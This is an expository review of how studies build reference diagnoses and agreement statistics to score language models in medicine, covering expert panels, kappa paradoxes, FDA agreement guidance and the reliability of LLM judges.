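The researchers used a program to convert every answer into a plain list of at most five diagnoses, and a language model to spell out the abbreviations. An emergency physician compared 100 of the rewritten lists with the originals and found one error. The graders also guessed whether each list came from a person or a model.

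One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. The other answered "can't tell" for 94.4% and guessed correctly for 3.1%. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding was successful. This seems slightly too generous for the first grader, who, if the percentages refer to all the lists, guessed for only 16.4% of them but was right about nine times out of ten.

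This probably didn't decide the result. If recognition was spread evenly, the first grader recognized about 23 of the 152 triage lists by o1 and Physician 1. To create the whole nine-patient gap, this grader would have had to change the outcome for nine of those 23 lists and persuade the other grader each time.

#### What the comparison leaves open

Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, objects in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (2026) that the study had only two comparison physicians and neither worked in emergency medicine. Panthagani also argues that emergency doctors deliberately list rare but potentially fatal conditions ahead of common harmless ones. A good list for chest pain might therefore omit the heartburn that the patient turned out to have. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre on urgency and immediate treatment.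 In a separate experiment on teaching cases, they counted how many dangerous diagnoses each list included, and o1-preview was not significantly better than the physicians.

Like the hit rate, the Bond scale rewards longer lists. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), a critique of the study, notes that on 101 of the teaching cases, o1-preview's first diagnosis was correct 66.3% of the time, and its first ten included the correct diagnosis 81.2% of the time. The limit of five diagnoses in the emergency experiment reduces the advantage of longer lists but doesn't remove it.

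The later records contained the treating doctors' assessments, so by the admission stage o1 and the comparison physicians could read what the hospital team thought was wrong. The internists who set the final diagnosis read the same notes. The 81.6% may therefore partly measure how well o1 extracts a diagnosis that someone has already made. This problem affects the triage scores less, although the triage data also included a presumptive diagnosis.

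### Hindsight

Brodeur and colleagues graded the triage lists against a diagnosis that drew on everything doctors learned later. This is reasonable for measuring how early a model can identify the eventual diagnosis, but it is a harsh test of whether a list was sensible at the time. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends judging a list on the information available when it was written, and not marking it down merely because the eventual diagnosis didn't come first.

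One solution is to set a separate reference for each stage. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this for 184 patients in an emergency intensive care unit in Shenzhen. Three senior specialists, who did not see the models' answers, each made one diagnosis from the first 24 hours of data and another from the full stay. A wider team of specialists settled their disagreements. Agreement on the main diagnosis was high, with a Fleiss kappa (the version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.82.

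The choice of reference may affect whether a model seems to improve as information accumulates. In Boston, where the reference stayed the same, o1's score rose from 67.1% at triage to 81.6% at admission. In Shenzhen, where the reference also drew on the new information, GPT-5.1's score went from 64.7% in the first 24 hours to 59.2% for the full stay, and the three other models' scores also fell slightly. None of these drops was statistically significant. The patients and models also differed between the two studies, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the reference.

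The Shenzhen scores are less certain than the kappa suggests, for two reasons. Zheng and colleagues excluded patients whose diagnosis remained in dispute, which removed some of the hardest cases. Also, although the specialists worked independently of the models, researchers still had to decide whether each answer matched. For the full stay, 58% to 72% of the answers they counted as correct did not match the reference code and were accepted only because the researchers judged the meaning equivalent. Without those answers, GPT-5.1 would fall from 109 correct cases to 31, and from second place to last. This conflicts with the paper's statement that the ranking was the same under strict matching.

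Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, went further in guarding against hindsight. Their three emergency physicians in Lille saw only what was known at triage, and did not see the nurse's decision, the models' answers or what happened to the patient. The physicians disagreed on the level of urgency for 155 of 657 patients (23.6%; Fleiss kappa 0.72), although assigning urgency is a simpler task than naming a disease. They settled these cases by discussion and then a majority vote.

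Some of the published figures from Lille are inconsistent. The nurses' levels reportedly matched the physicians' for only 30.3% of patients, yet the nurses and physicians assigned identical numbers of patients to each level. The paper also reports that the two differed by more than one level for 47 patients, but another of its figures implies that they did so for about half of all patients. Scores measured against this reference therefore warrant some caution.

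| Study | Who set the reference | What they saw | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Two internists | Full record and follow-up visits | Kappa 0.51 for grading the lists |
| Zheng and colleagues | Three intensive care specialists | First 24 hours, then the full stay | Kappa 0.82 for the main diagnosis |
| Lansiaux and colleagues | Three emergency physicians | Triage information only | Kappa 0.72 for the level of urgency |
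| Bassett and colleagues | Two specialists in the patient's field | Full record of the admission | Kappa 0.41 between panels scoring the same diagnoses |

The kappas describe different tasks, so they don't show that the Shenzhen panel was better than the others.

### Reporting the method

Bertens and colleagues found that 67 of the 81 studies (83%) left out key information about the panel's methods. The most common gap was the decision process, which 56 studies described incompletely. Reporting did not improve over time, even after the publication of the first STARD checklist, which had no specific items on panels.

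Researchers now have more guidance, including *The LEADING guideline*, which sets reporting standards for expert panels and two related methods. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, lists STARD-AI and TRIPOD-LLM among the existing standards for medical AI. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that use language models for diagnosis or prognosis, and Zheng and colleagues followed it. Lansiaux and colleagues followed the related TRIPOD-AI, but following a guideline doesn't guarantee sound figures.

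Bertens and colleagues single out the phrase "consensus diagnosis" as too vague, because it can mean that a group discussed the diagnosis or only that a panel was involved. A study of prescriptions could instead give enough detail for another team to repeat the review, for example: "Two internists separately wrote one reason for each of 200 prescriptions, using the discharge summary and drug list but not the model's answer. They chose 'cannot tell' for 31. A pharmacist settled the 22 disagreements."

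### Limits of chart review

Reviewers can't recover facts that nobody recorded. A careful panel that read the 74-year-old's chart would probably give atrial fibrillation as the reason for her metoprolol, perhaps unanimously. In the memory clinic study, only one of the three experts thought the written information was sufficient, and two wanted a real clinical picture or to see the patient.

New studies can collect some of the missing facts. *Symptom checkers* (2026) proposes that a panel review each case after a set period, with follow-up by telephone or other means. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), three internists established each clinic patient's final diagnosis from the chart eight weeks after the visit, without seeing the AI system's output. For prescriptions, researchers could ask the doctor within a day or two of the order. Researchers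 can't do any of this for the de-identified patients in MIMIC-IV. Follow-up also brings back an earlier problem, since some patients will be lost and doctors will order more tests for others.

Reviewers may also repeat the treating team's mistakes, as the billing coder did with the patient's atrial fibrillation. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the panel original evidence, such as the heart tracing, instead of someone's interpretation of it. Only nine of the 81 studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed gave panels any test results in their original form.

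Time and money limit how much expert review researchers can do. Bassett and colleagues put the cost of their panels at about $40 per case, or $12,000 for 300 cases, and chose that number because of limited time and money. The memory clinic experts took about six minutes to assess a short case summary, and almost nine more to discuss each case on which they disagreed. At six minutes per assessment, two reviewers would need a combined 200 hours to each assess 1,000 prescriptions, before any discussion. Full hospital charts take longer to review and may also be harder for models. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the Boston study, acknowledged in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that o1 would probably have done less well with the records of a month-long stay.

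To save time, some researchers send only the difficult cases to the full panel, as in 22 of the studies in the 2013 review. As with discrepancy analysis, this leaves mistakes that the first reviewers share unchecked. Also sending the panel a random sample of the cases on which the first reviewers agreed would show how often they share mistakes, provided the panel gets some evidence that they did not have.

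## Agreement statistics and what they can show

When two clinicians review the same charts separately, researchers can count how often their diagnoses match without knowing which are right. They can do the same for a clinician and a language model. Researchers can report the result in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same data.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Suppose two raters each answer a yes-or-no question about each of *n* patients, such as whether the doctor prescribed metoprolol for atrial fibrillation. Both say yes for *a* patients and both say no for *d*. Only the first rater says yes for *b* patients, and only the second for *c*.

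| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | (*a* + *d*) ÷ *n* | Share of patients with matching answers |
| Positive agreement | 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *b* + *c*) | Share of all yes answers that the other rater matched |
| Negative agreement | 2*d* ÷ (2*d* + *b* + *c*) | Share of all no answers that the other rater matched |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | How far the raters got from chance agreement (0) to perfect agreement (1) |

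Chance agreement is the share of patients on whom two raters would agree, on average, if each gave the same number of yes answers but to random patients. If the first rater says yes to a share *p* of patients and the second to a share *q*, chance agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

*Fleiss' kappa* uses the same formula for three or more raters. Observed agreement on a prescription is the share of pairs of raters who agree. If two raters think a patient takes gabapentin for nerve pain and a third thinks it is for seizures, one of the three pairs agrees. To get chance agreement, we square each answer's share of the ratings and add the squares. Suppose three raters are unanimous on 70 of 100 prescriptions and split two to one on the other 30, and 60% of their answers are "nerve pain" and 40% are "seizures". Average observed agreement is 0.70 + 0.30 × ⅓ = 0.80, chance agreement is 0.6² +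 0.4² = 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

### The same agreement with different kappas

Suppose two raters label 1,000 items and disagree on 10, with each saying yes to five that the other rejects. In one case each rater says yes to 15 items, and in the other each says yes to 500.

| | 15 yes answers each | 500 yes answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 10 | 495 |
| Only one yes | 10 | 10 |
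| Both no | 980 | 495 |
| Percent agreement | 99% | 99% |
| Positive agreement | 67% | 99% |
| Negative agreement | 99.5% | 99% |
| Chance agreement | 97% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.98 |

Two raters who disagree on 10 of 1,000 items can have a kappa of 0.66 or 0.98, depending on how often they answer yes. Kappa is one minus the ratio of actual disagreements to those expected by chance. If each rater answers yes 15 times, about 30 disagreements are expected by chance, and the actual 10 are 34% of that. If each answers yes 500 times, 500 are expected, and the actual 10 are 2% of that.

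Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this as a paradox in *High agreement but low kappa* (1990). They also described a second paradox, in which raters who differ more in how often they say yes get a higher kappa. If two raters agree on 60 of 100 patients, kappa can be 0.13 when they say yes to 60 and 70 patients, but 0.26 when they say yes to 60 and 30. Kilem Gwet later devised AC1, which AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* presents as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa. AC1 has the same form as kappa but defines chance agreement as 2*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the two raters' average share of yes answers. It gives 0.99 for the first column of the table and 0.98 for the second.

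I think the first paradox is mostly correct behaviour. A rater who answered no to every item without reading the charts would agree with either rater in the first column on 98.5% of items, so 99% agreement is little evidence of skill. Kappa would be zero for this rater, but AC1 would be 0.98. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar case, in which all the agreements were on the same one of the two possible answers. Kappa was negative, while AC1 stayed very close to percent agreement.

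Kappa's critics have a stronger case when researchers compare kappas between studies. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* discusses how strongly kappa depends on how common the condition is. For example, suppose two reviewers each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors are unrelated. If half of the patients have the condition, kappa is 0.72. If 2% have it, kappa is 0.23, although the reviewers are just as good. Positive agreement also falls, from 86% to 28%, because most of the yes answers are now false positives.

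Verbal labels for kappa don't solve this problem. On the most common scale, by Landis and Koch, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these cut-offs are arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. The labels also don't carry over to AC1 (*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*).

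*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* favours reporting positive and negative agreement separately. Publishing the four counts from the two-by-two agreement table is better still, because readers can then calculate any of these measures.

### Symptoms in the notes of patients with possible sepsis

Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025), in *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, provide an example of high agreement on mostly negative answers. They used Llama 3 8B, a small and now outdated Meta model, to label the admission notes of 93,674 patients who arrived at five Massachusetts hospitals with a possible infection. The model listed the signs and symptoms each patient had on arrival, using a list of 404 terms such as "fever" and "cough".

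To check the labels, an infectious disease physician read 303 of the notes and chose up to ten terms for each. An internal medicine resident did the same for 100 of these notes. Neither physician saw the model's labels or the other's. Each note required 404 yes-or-no decisions, so the 303 notes gave 122,412 decisions to compare.

| | Notes | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
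| Model, scored against first physician | 303 | 99.3% | 69.7% | 68.4% | 0.69 |
| First physician, scored against second | 100 | 99.3% | 69.7% | 76.6% | 0.73 |
| Model, scored against second physician | 100 | 99.1% | 64.2% | 68.2% | 0.66 |

The model's accuracy was 99.3%, but a program that never reported any symptom would be about 99% accurate, because, judging by the figures, the first physician probably chose only four or five terms per note. The model missed 30% of the symptoms that the physician chose, and the physician had not chosen 32% of the symptoms that the model reported.

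The last two rows give the fairest comparison of the model with a physician, because they use the same 100 notes and the same reference. The model did worse than the first physician on every measure, and the 95% confidence intervals for kappa (0.62 to 0.69 for the model and 0.70 to 0.76 for the physician) don't overlap. Pak and colleagues conclude that the model performed on par with physicians, but "slightly worse than a physician" would be a better description. This is still an impressive result for a small model.

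The list of terms may also have favoured the model. Pak and colleagues built it from symptoms that an earlier run of the model had extracted from the notes. If the model consistently overlooked a symptom, that symptom might not have been on the list, and the physicians couldn't have chosen it. The list had 404 terms, so this probably made little difference.

#### What "as good as a second physician" means

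If a model agrees with one physician as often as a second physician does, researchers who replace the second physician with the model should see about as many disagreements. This is useful when they have 93,674 notes to label, but it applies only to that task. Finding a symptom that someone wrote down is easier than inferring an unwritten reason for a prescription, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model could work out why the 74-year-old takes metoprolol.

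A comparison with physicians also depends on which physicians are chosen. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three levels of risk. Their kappas against an agreed reference ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. Five of 11 language models equalled or exceeded the clinicians' pooled kappa of 0.52, but a model could reach 0.52 and still be far worse than the best clinician.

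Two raters with the same kappa can also make different kinds of mistakes. Several of the models' answers in that study were wrong by two risk levels, an error none of the clinicians made. A model used on a whole database may repeat one mistake thousands of times, whereas the mistakes of many physicians would vary more.

Neither comparison shows that the physicians were right. Pak and colleagues note that patients who are too ill to speak may have symptoms that are missing from the notes. The model and both physicians would miss these symptoms, which would count as agreement.

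### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose a model and a physician give the same yes-or-no answer for 90 of 100 patients. An argument that the model is accurate might go like this:

1. The model and the physician agree on 90% of patients.
2. Each is right more often than wrong, and they are equally accurate.
3. Their mistakes are unrelated.
4. Each is therefore right for about 95% of patients.

If two sets of diagnoses are each right for 95% of patients and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right for about 90% of patients and both will be wrong for fewer than 1%. However, the researchers have measured only how often each is right, not whether their mistakes are unrelated.

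The second premise is often plausible for physicians, but accepting it for the model means assuming much of what the researchers want to find out. The third premise is the weakest. The physician and the model may both misread the same ambiguous abbreviation. Two physicians may have learned the same outdated rule in training, and two language models may have learned it from the same web pages. The chart may also mislead everyone who reads it, as the 74-year-old's chart does.

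Suppose 20 of the 100 charts contain a false statement that both the model and the physician repeat. They both diagnose another 70 patients correctly. They disagree on the last 10, and each is right for 5 of those. Agreement is still 90%, but each is right for only 75% of patients.

Without the second and third premises, researchers can infer very little about accuracy from 90% agreement. When two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one is right, so the 10 disagreements in 100 cases contain 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The two raters' average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if all their shared answers are wrong, to 95%, if all are right. With three or more sources, researchers can try to estimate accuracy from the pattern of agreements, but they still need assumptions about shared mistakes.

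### Reporting agreement instead of sensitivity

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, addressed this problem in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The guidance, which is not binding, advises test makers not to use the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" when they have no reference standard and can't construct one. It recommends reporting *positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement* instead, along with the full table of counts. The calculations are the same as for sensitivity and specificity, but the new names make clear that the comparison method may be wrong.

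Positive percent agreement, unlike the positive agreement defined above, treats one of the two methods as the comparator. In one of the FDA's examples, a new test and an older method are both positive for 40 people, only the older method is positive for 19, and only the new test is positive for one. The new test's positive percent agreement with the older method is 40 of 59, or 68%. If the 19 and the 1 are swapped, it is 40 of 41, or 98%. Positive agreement is 80% either way, so it can't show whether the new test finds too few cases or too many. Percent agreement also stays the same, at 96.5%, and the FDA discourages reporting it or kappa alone.

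In an example from the FDA, a new test and an older method agree on 211 of 220 people, but a reference standard shows that both are wrong about seven of those 211. Positive percent agreement is 91%, higher than the new test's true sensitivity of 86%. When the FDA quadruples the number of people without the condition and keeps both methods' error patterns the same, positive percent agreement falls to 77%.

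The FDA also warns against discrepancy analysis, which applies a third test only to the cases where the first two disagree. In the 220-person example, this raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The recalculated figure can never be lower than the original, and the FDA notes that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise it.

Studies that score language models against billing codes could follow the same advice. "The model had 54% positive percent agreement with the billing codes" is awkward, but readers are less likely to conclude from it that the model missed 46% of the patients' diseases.

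### When experts disagree

Disagreement among experts limits the score that even an excellent model can get. Suppose a researcher asks why 100 patients take metoprolol, and the reference for each is one clinician's choice between atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure. For 60 of the charts, 95% of clinicians would choose the same reason, while clinicians would split evenly on the other 40.

| | 60 clear charts | 40 unclear charts | Expected score |
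|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the more common answer | 57 matches | 20 matches | 77% |
| Another clinician | 54.3 matches | 20 matches | 74% |
| Coin flip | 30 matches | 20 matches | 50% |

No model that has only the chart can score above 77% on average. On the unclear charts, the best possible model, a clinician and a coin flip all get the same score. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. A model can outscore the clinician here, 77% to 74%, by always choosing the more popular answer.

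#### Keeping the range of opinions

Researchers usually combine experts' answers into one label, for example by majority vote, and treat that label as certain. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, propose keeping the uncertainty in the score. They distinguish *annotation uncertainty*, which more experts or better-trained ones can reduce, from *inherent uncertainty*, which arises because the available information isn't enough to determine the answer.

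In a simplified version of their method, the researcher treats a chart's reviewers as a sample from all the clinicians who could have reviewed it. If two of three reviewers say that a patient takes metoprolol for atrial fibrillation and the third says high blood pressure, the researcher calculates how likely it is that most of all such clinicians would choose atrial fibrillation. The probability is 69% if every possible split among the clinicians was equally likely beforehand. A model that answers "atrial fibrillation" then gets 0.69 of a point, and one that answers "high blood pressure" gets 0.31. Under a majority vote, the same answers would get 1 and 0.

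If 20 of 30 reviewers choose atrial fibrillation, the probability that it is the more popular answer among reviewers in general rises to 96%. The extra reviewers have removed most of the annotation uncertainty about this. But a third of them still disagree, and if they disagree because the chart is ambiguous, adding more reviewers won't resolve the disagreement.

Stutz and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to photographs of skin problems, with 419 possible conditions. Six dermatologists gave ranked lists of diagnoses for one lesion. Three put hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, first or joint first. Five included melanoma, a dangerous cancer, but only one put it alone in first place. Two image classifiers each returned three conditions. Both lists included hemangioma, but only one included melanoma. If hemangioma were the only accepted answer, both classifiers would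 get full credit. In one version of the new method, the classifier that included melanoma scored 100% and the other 70%.

The most likely diagnosis was significantly uncertain for at least a quarter of the dermatology cases. A classifier's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible set of answers served as the reference, enough to change which of two similar classifiers looks better. Two dermatologists who discussed some of the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to annotator mistakes.

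The method has two weaknesses. Researchers must decide how much to trust the experts, so Stutz and colleagues report results for several levels of trust. The method also assumes that the experts' answers are independent, given the underlying range of opinion. If all six dermatologists make the same mistake, the method assigns high certainty to a wrong answer.

### Testing whether a model can replace a reviewer

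Researchers who want to use a model in place of a clinician need a rule for deciding whether the model agrees well enough with the other clinicians. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

One test compares a model with human annotators by leaving out each annotator in turn. For each item, researchers check whether the model's answer or the left-out annotator's answer is closer to the remaining annotators' answers, and a tie counts for both. They then subtract an allowance from the left-out annotator's score, because human work costs more, and test whether the model's score is significantly higher, correcting for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

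The allowance can decide the result. Suppose three clinicians label 100 charts, and researchers leave out each clinician in turn to compare that clinician and the model with the other two. Each time, the model is closer to the other two on 10 charts, the clinician is closer on 10, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the model and the clinician each score 90%. The model passes with an allowance of 10 percentage points but fails with no allowance, because it isn't better than the clinicians. Researchers should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the results, and keep it small if a wrong label could do serious harm.

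Calderon and colleagues tested six language models, now outdated, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. They suggest that researchers can "confidently rely on" the labels of a model that passes, which is too strong for predicted diagnoses. The test is designed for cases where no verified answers exist, and it uses the other annotators' labels instead. If the clinicians all wrongly think the 74-year-old takes metoprolol for atrial fibrillation, a model that correctly answers "high blood pressure" loses on that chart.

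The original test was designed for datasets in which the same people label every item, but clinicians often divide the charts among themselves. Keeping only the charts that everyone labelled can leave an unusual sample. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) made a similar comparison, which required separate answers from three dermatologists. Of the 318 cases that all three had considered gradable, only 78 were usable, and the dermatologists had been less confident about these than about the other 240.

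*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the need for shared annotators. It repeatedly draws a few human answers for each item, replaces one with the model's answer, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. In experiments on real data, language models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task. A model that passes when listing symptoms would therefore need to be tested again before it replaced a clinician in judging why doctors prescribed a drug.

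## Language models as judges of diagnoses

A study that compares 20 models on 1,000 patients with 14 diagnoses each has 280,000 diagnoses to check, far more than clinicians could read. Researchers therefore often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 articles on this practice.

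### Matching two answers and judging a diagnosis

The difficulty of the judge's task depends on what the researchers give it.

| What the judge receives | Question | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and reference answer | Do they name the same disease? | Knowledge of medical synonyms |
| Prediction and patient's record | Does the record support the diagnosis? | The ability to diagnose |
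| Prediction, reference answer and record | Is the prediction close enough, given the data? | Both |

Suppose the reference lists "postherpetic neuralgia" as the reason the 74-year-old takes gabapentin, and a model answers "nerve pain after shingles". A judge given both phrases only has to check whether they mean the same thing. Without the reference, it has to work out from her record why she takes gabapentin, which was the model's original task. Her record doesn't mention shingles, so the judge might reject the right answer, or accept "seizures" because gabapentin treats them.

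Language models can be very good at judging whether a response matches a known answer. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, GPT-5-mini compared free-text responses with known answers. It agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of 200 responses, half of which it had accepted and half rejected. The annotator was one of the researchers, not a clinician. Judging whether an answer is medically sound seems to be harder. In *CLExEval* (2026), which evaluates clinical reasoning, GPT-4o-mini gave passing scores to nearly half of the answers that experts had agreed were failures. GPT-4o-mini is older and weaker than GPT-5-mini, so the harder task explains only part of the difference in performance.

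Language models can also match diagnoses poorly, with errors in either direction. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with physicians' on whether each of 1,176 lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one. GPT-4 rejected 189 of the 825 lists that the physicians accepted (23%) and accepted 21 of the 351 that they rejected (6%). Overall, GPT-4 judged 56% of the lists correct, compared with 70% for the physicians.

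*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini as a judge. The judge received a model's diagnosis and a list of answer options, and picked the option that the diagnosis described. It wasn't told which option was correct, which kept it from matching a vague diagnosis to the correct option just because that option was correct. Two resident physicians then did the same task for 70 diagnoses without seeing the judge's choices. The judge rarely missed a valid match, but the residents confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. This affected the study's overall scores less than the figure suggests, because the judge scored only the answers that a simpler program couldn't.

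*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that LLM judges agreed with experts on 66 to 96% of items across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. LLM judges can also agree with experts more closely than a second group of clinicians does. In Johannesburg, Bassett and colleagues compared their expert panels' scores for each diagnosis with those from a group of LLM judges and from a second human panel. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the answers in the same order. It was 0.68 for the LLM judges and 0.40 for the second panel, though that panel scored only 30 cases.

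### One thousand admissions, two judges and no physician

Sarvari and Al-fagih, who work at the company Rhazes AI, relied on LLM judges for their whole evaluation. They asked 21 language models, all now superseded, to diagnose patients from the records of 1,000 MIMIC-IV admissions. These admissions had 14,403 billing codes, or about 14 each. A judge marked each code as a hit or a miss, or excluded it because it wasn't a diagnosis or couldn't be inferred from the data. Only hits and misses count towards the hit rate.

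The best model, Gemini 2.5, had a hit rate of 97.4%, or 5,767 of 5,921 codes. But the judge had excluded another 8,482 codes, so the hits were 40% of all the codes. The table shows five of the models that GPT-4.1 judged.

| Model | Hits | Misses | Excluded | Hit rate | Hits as a share of all codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 5,767 | 154 | 8,482 | 97.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,394 | 181 | 8,828 | 96.8% | 37.5% |
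| Claude 4 Opus | 5,061 | 256 | 9,086 | 95.2% | 35.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5,113 | 359 | 8,931 | 93.4% | 35.5% |
| o4-mini | 4,630 | 415 | 9,358 | 91.8% | 32.1% |

The 40% isn't Gemini's true accuracy either, because no model could have inferred some of the excluded codes, such as homelessness. But whether a code is inferable depends on the patient's data, which were the same for every model, so the number of inferable codes should have been the same in every row. Instead it ranged from 5,045 for o4-mini to 5,921 for Gemini 2.5.

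The order of the judge's steps probably explains much of this. In the published examples, the judge first checked whether the model's answer covered the code, and if so, counted the code as a hit. If not, it assessed whether anyone could have inferred the code from the data. The abstract describes these steps in the opposite order. A lucky guess therefore adds a hit, while not guessing may not lower the model's score, because the judge can exclude the code.

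This rule makes weaker models look closer to the best one. If the 5,921 codes counted for Gemini had been a fixed list for every model, o4-mini's hit rate would have been at most 78%. The rule also affects the models' ranking. Claude 4 Opus has a higher hit rate than Llama 4 Scout, although Llama found more of the codes.

#### Changing the judge

Sarvari and Al-fagih first used an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge. GPT-4.1 scored highest, so they then made it the judge, expecting it to be better at judging too. Both judges evaluated diagnoses that GPT-4.1 made with the same prompt.

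| Judge | Hits | Misses | Excluded | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7,229 | 17 | 7,157 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,394 | 181 | 8,828 | 96.8% |

The hit rate fell by only three percentage points, but the number of hits fell by a quarter. Of the 1,835 lost hits, 164 show up as extra misses and 1,671 as extra exclusions, which don't lower the hit rate. The exclusion rule therefore hid most of the disagreement between the two judges.

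GPT-4 Turbo judged some predictions very leniently. For one patient with a code for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, it counted a prediction of mild heart failure as a hit because heart failure can cause such rhythms. GPT-4.1 excluded the code because the data included no heart tracing. For another patient, GPT-4 Turbo accepted delirium because the model being judged had listed it as an alternative. Every model had been instructed to give three alternatives to each main diagnosis, which gave it many extra chances of a hit.

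Changing the judge also reversed the order of two models on the same patients. With this prompt, GPT-4 Turbo gave o3-mini 98.7% and GPT-4o at least 99.3%, while GPT-4.1 gave them 96.6% and 93.0%. This reversal casts doubt on Sarvari and Al-fagih's expectation that the models' relative rankings will hold on more complete data from other hospitals.

Newer judges also disagree. *ASCENT* (2026), a test of step-by-step diagnosis, had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 judge the same 313 diagnoses. They gave the same verdict on 84% of them, but F1 was 0.08 higher with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Comparing judges shows that the score depends on the judge, but it doesn't show which judge is right.

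#### Giving the judge the same reference document

Sarvari and Al-fagih also tested whether GPT-4o would diagnose better if a search step gave it normal ranges for laboratory tests. Its average hit rate over three runs was 92.5% with the ranges and 91.7% without them, a statistically significant gain. But the judge had the ranges too, and the gain was not significant when the judge didn't have them.

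Giving the judge the ranges also lowered the score for GPT-4o's original diagnoses from 93.0% to 91.7%, even though the diagnoses had not changed. This drop was larger than the gain the experiment was designed to measure.

The result has two plausible explanations. A judge with the ranges may be more accurate because it can identify a low sodium value and recognize when the model has missed the diagnosis. Or the judge and the model may agree more often only because they use the same document. Physicians' verdicts on a sample of the codes could help distinguish these explanations, but the study has none.

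#### The argument for the method and its known errors

Sarvari and Al-fagih argue that a judge can consider which diagnoses the available data can distinguish, while a fixed rule for matching codes can't. For example, if the record included the tests that separate type 1 from type 2 diabetes, they would count confusing the two as a miss, even though both can fall in the same CCSR category. Using a judge also let them include 1,000 patients, when similar studies typically had fewer than 100. They add that in their earlier study of older models, three doctors found the automated evaluation reliable.

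This is a good argument for using a judge, but it doesn't show that these judges were accurate. Sarvari and Al-fagih acknowledge that no human reviewed the verdicts, and they list several errors by GPT-4 Turbo:

- It counted codes as hits when it should have excluded them.
- It misunderstood the word "related", and treated chronic lung disease as already covered by a diagnosis of heart failure.
- It treated some diagnoses from the patient's history as covered when the model had not predicted them.
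- It sometimes gave a one-word answer without its reasoning, and the program that read its answers then counted codes such as unemployment as hits.

Sarvari and Al-fagih say that these errors probably inflated the hit rate, and they recommend GPT-4.1 or a similarly strict judge, ideally with expert review. Peer reviewers had also advised having people check the evaluation. The *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews* (2025) answers another part of the reviewers' comment but does not address this advice.

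The published margins of error don't account for the judge's mistakes. Gemini's 95% confidence interval, 97.0 to 97.8%, was calculated as if every verdict were right. The two judges differ by three points on GPT-4.1, so the real uncertainty is much larger.

### A physician checks MIRA's judge

Ferber and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare discharge codes with the diagnoses made by their AI agent MIRA and by the physicians they tested against it. This judge had an easier task than the judge in Sarvari and Al-fagih's study, because each patient had one main diagnosis from a set of eight diseases and the judge didn't have to decide which diagnoses could be inferred.

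A board-certified physician rated 200 of the cases without knowing whether MIRA or a person had made the diagnosis. The physician agreed with the judge on 193 of them (96.5%). Most of the seven disagreements were about how specific an answer had to be, such as whether "possible lung infection or tumor progression" should count as pneumonia.

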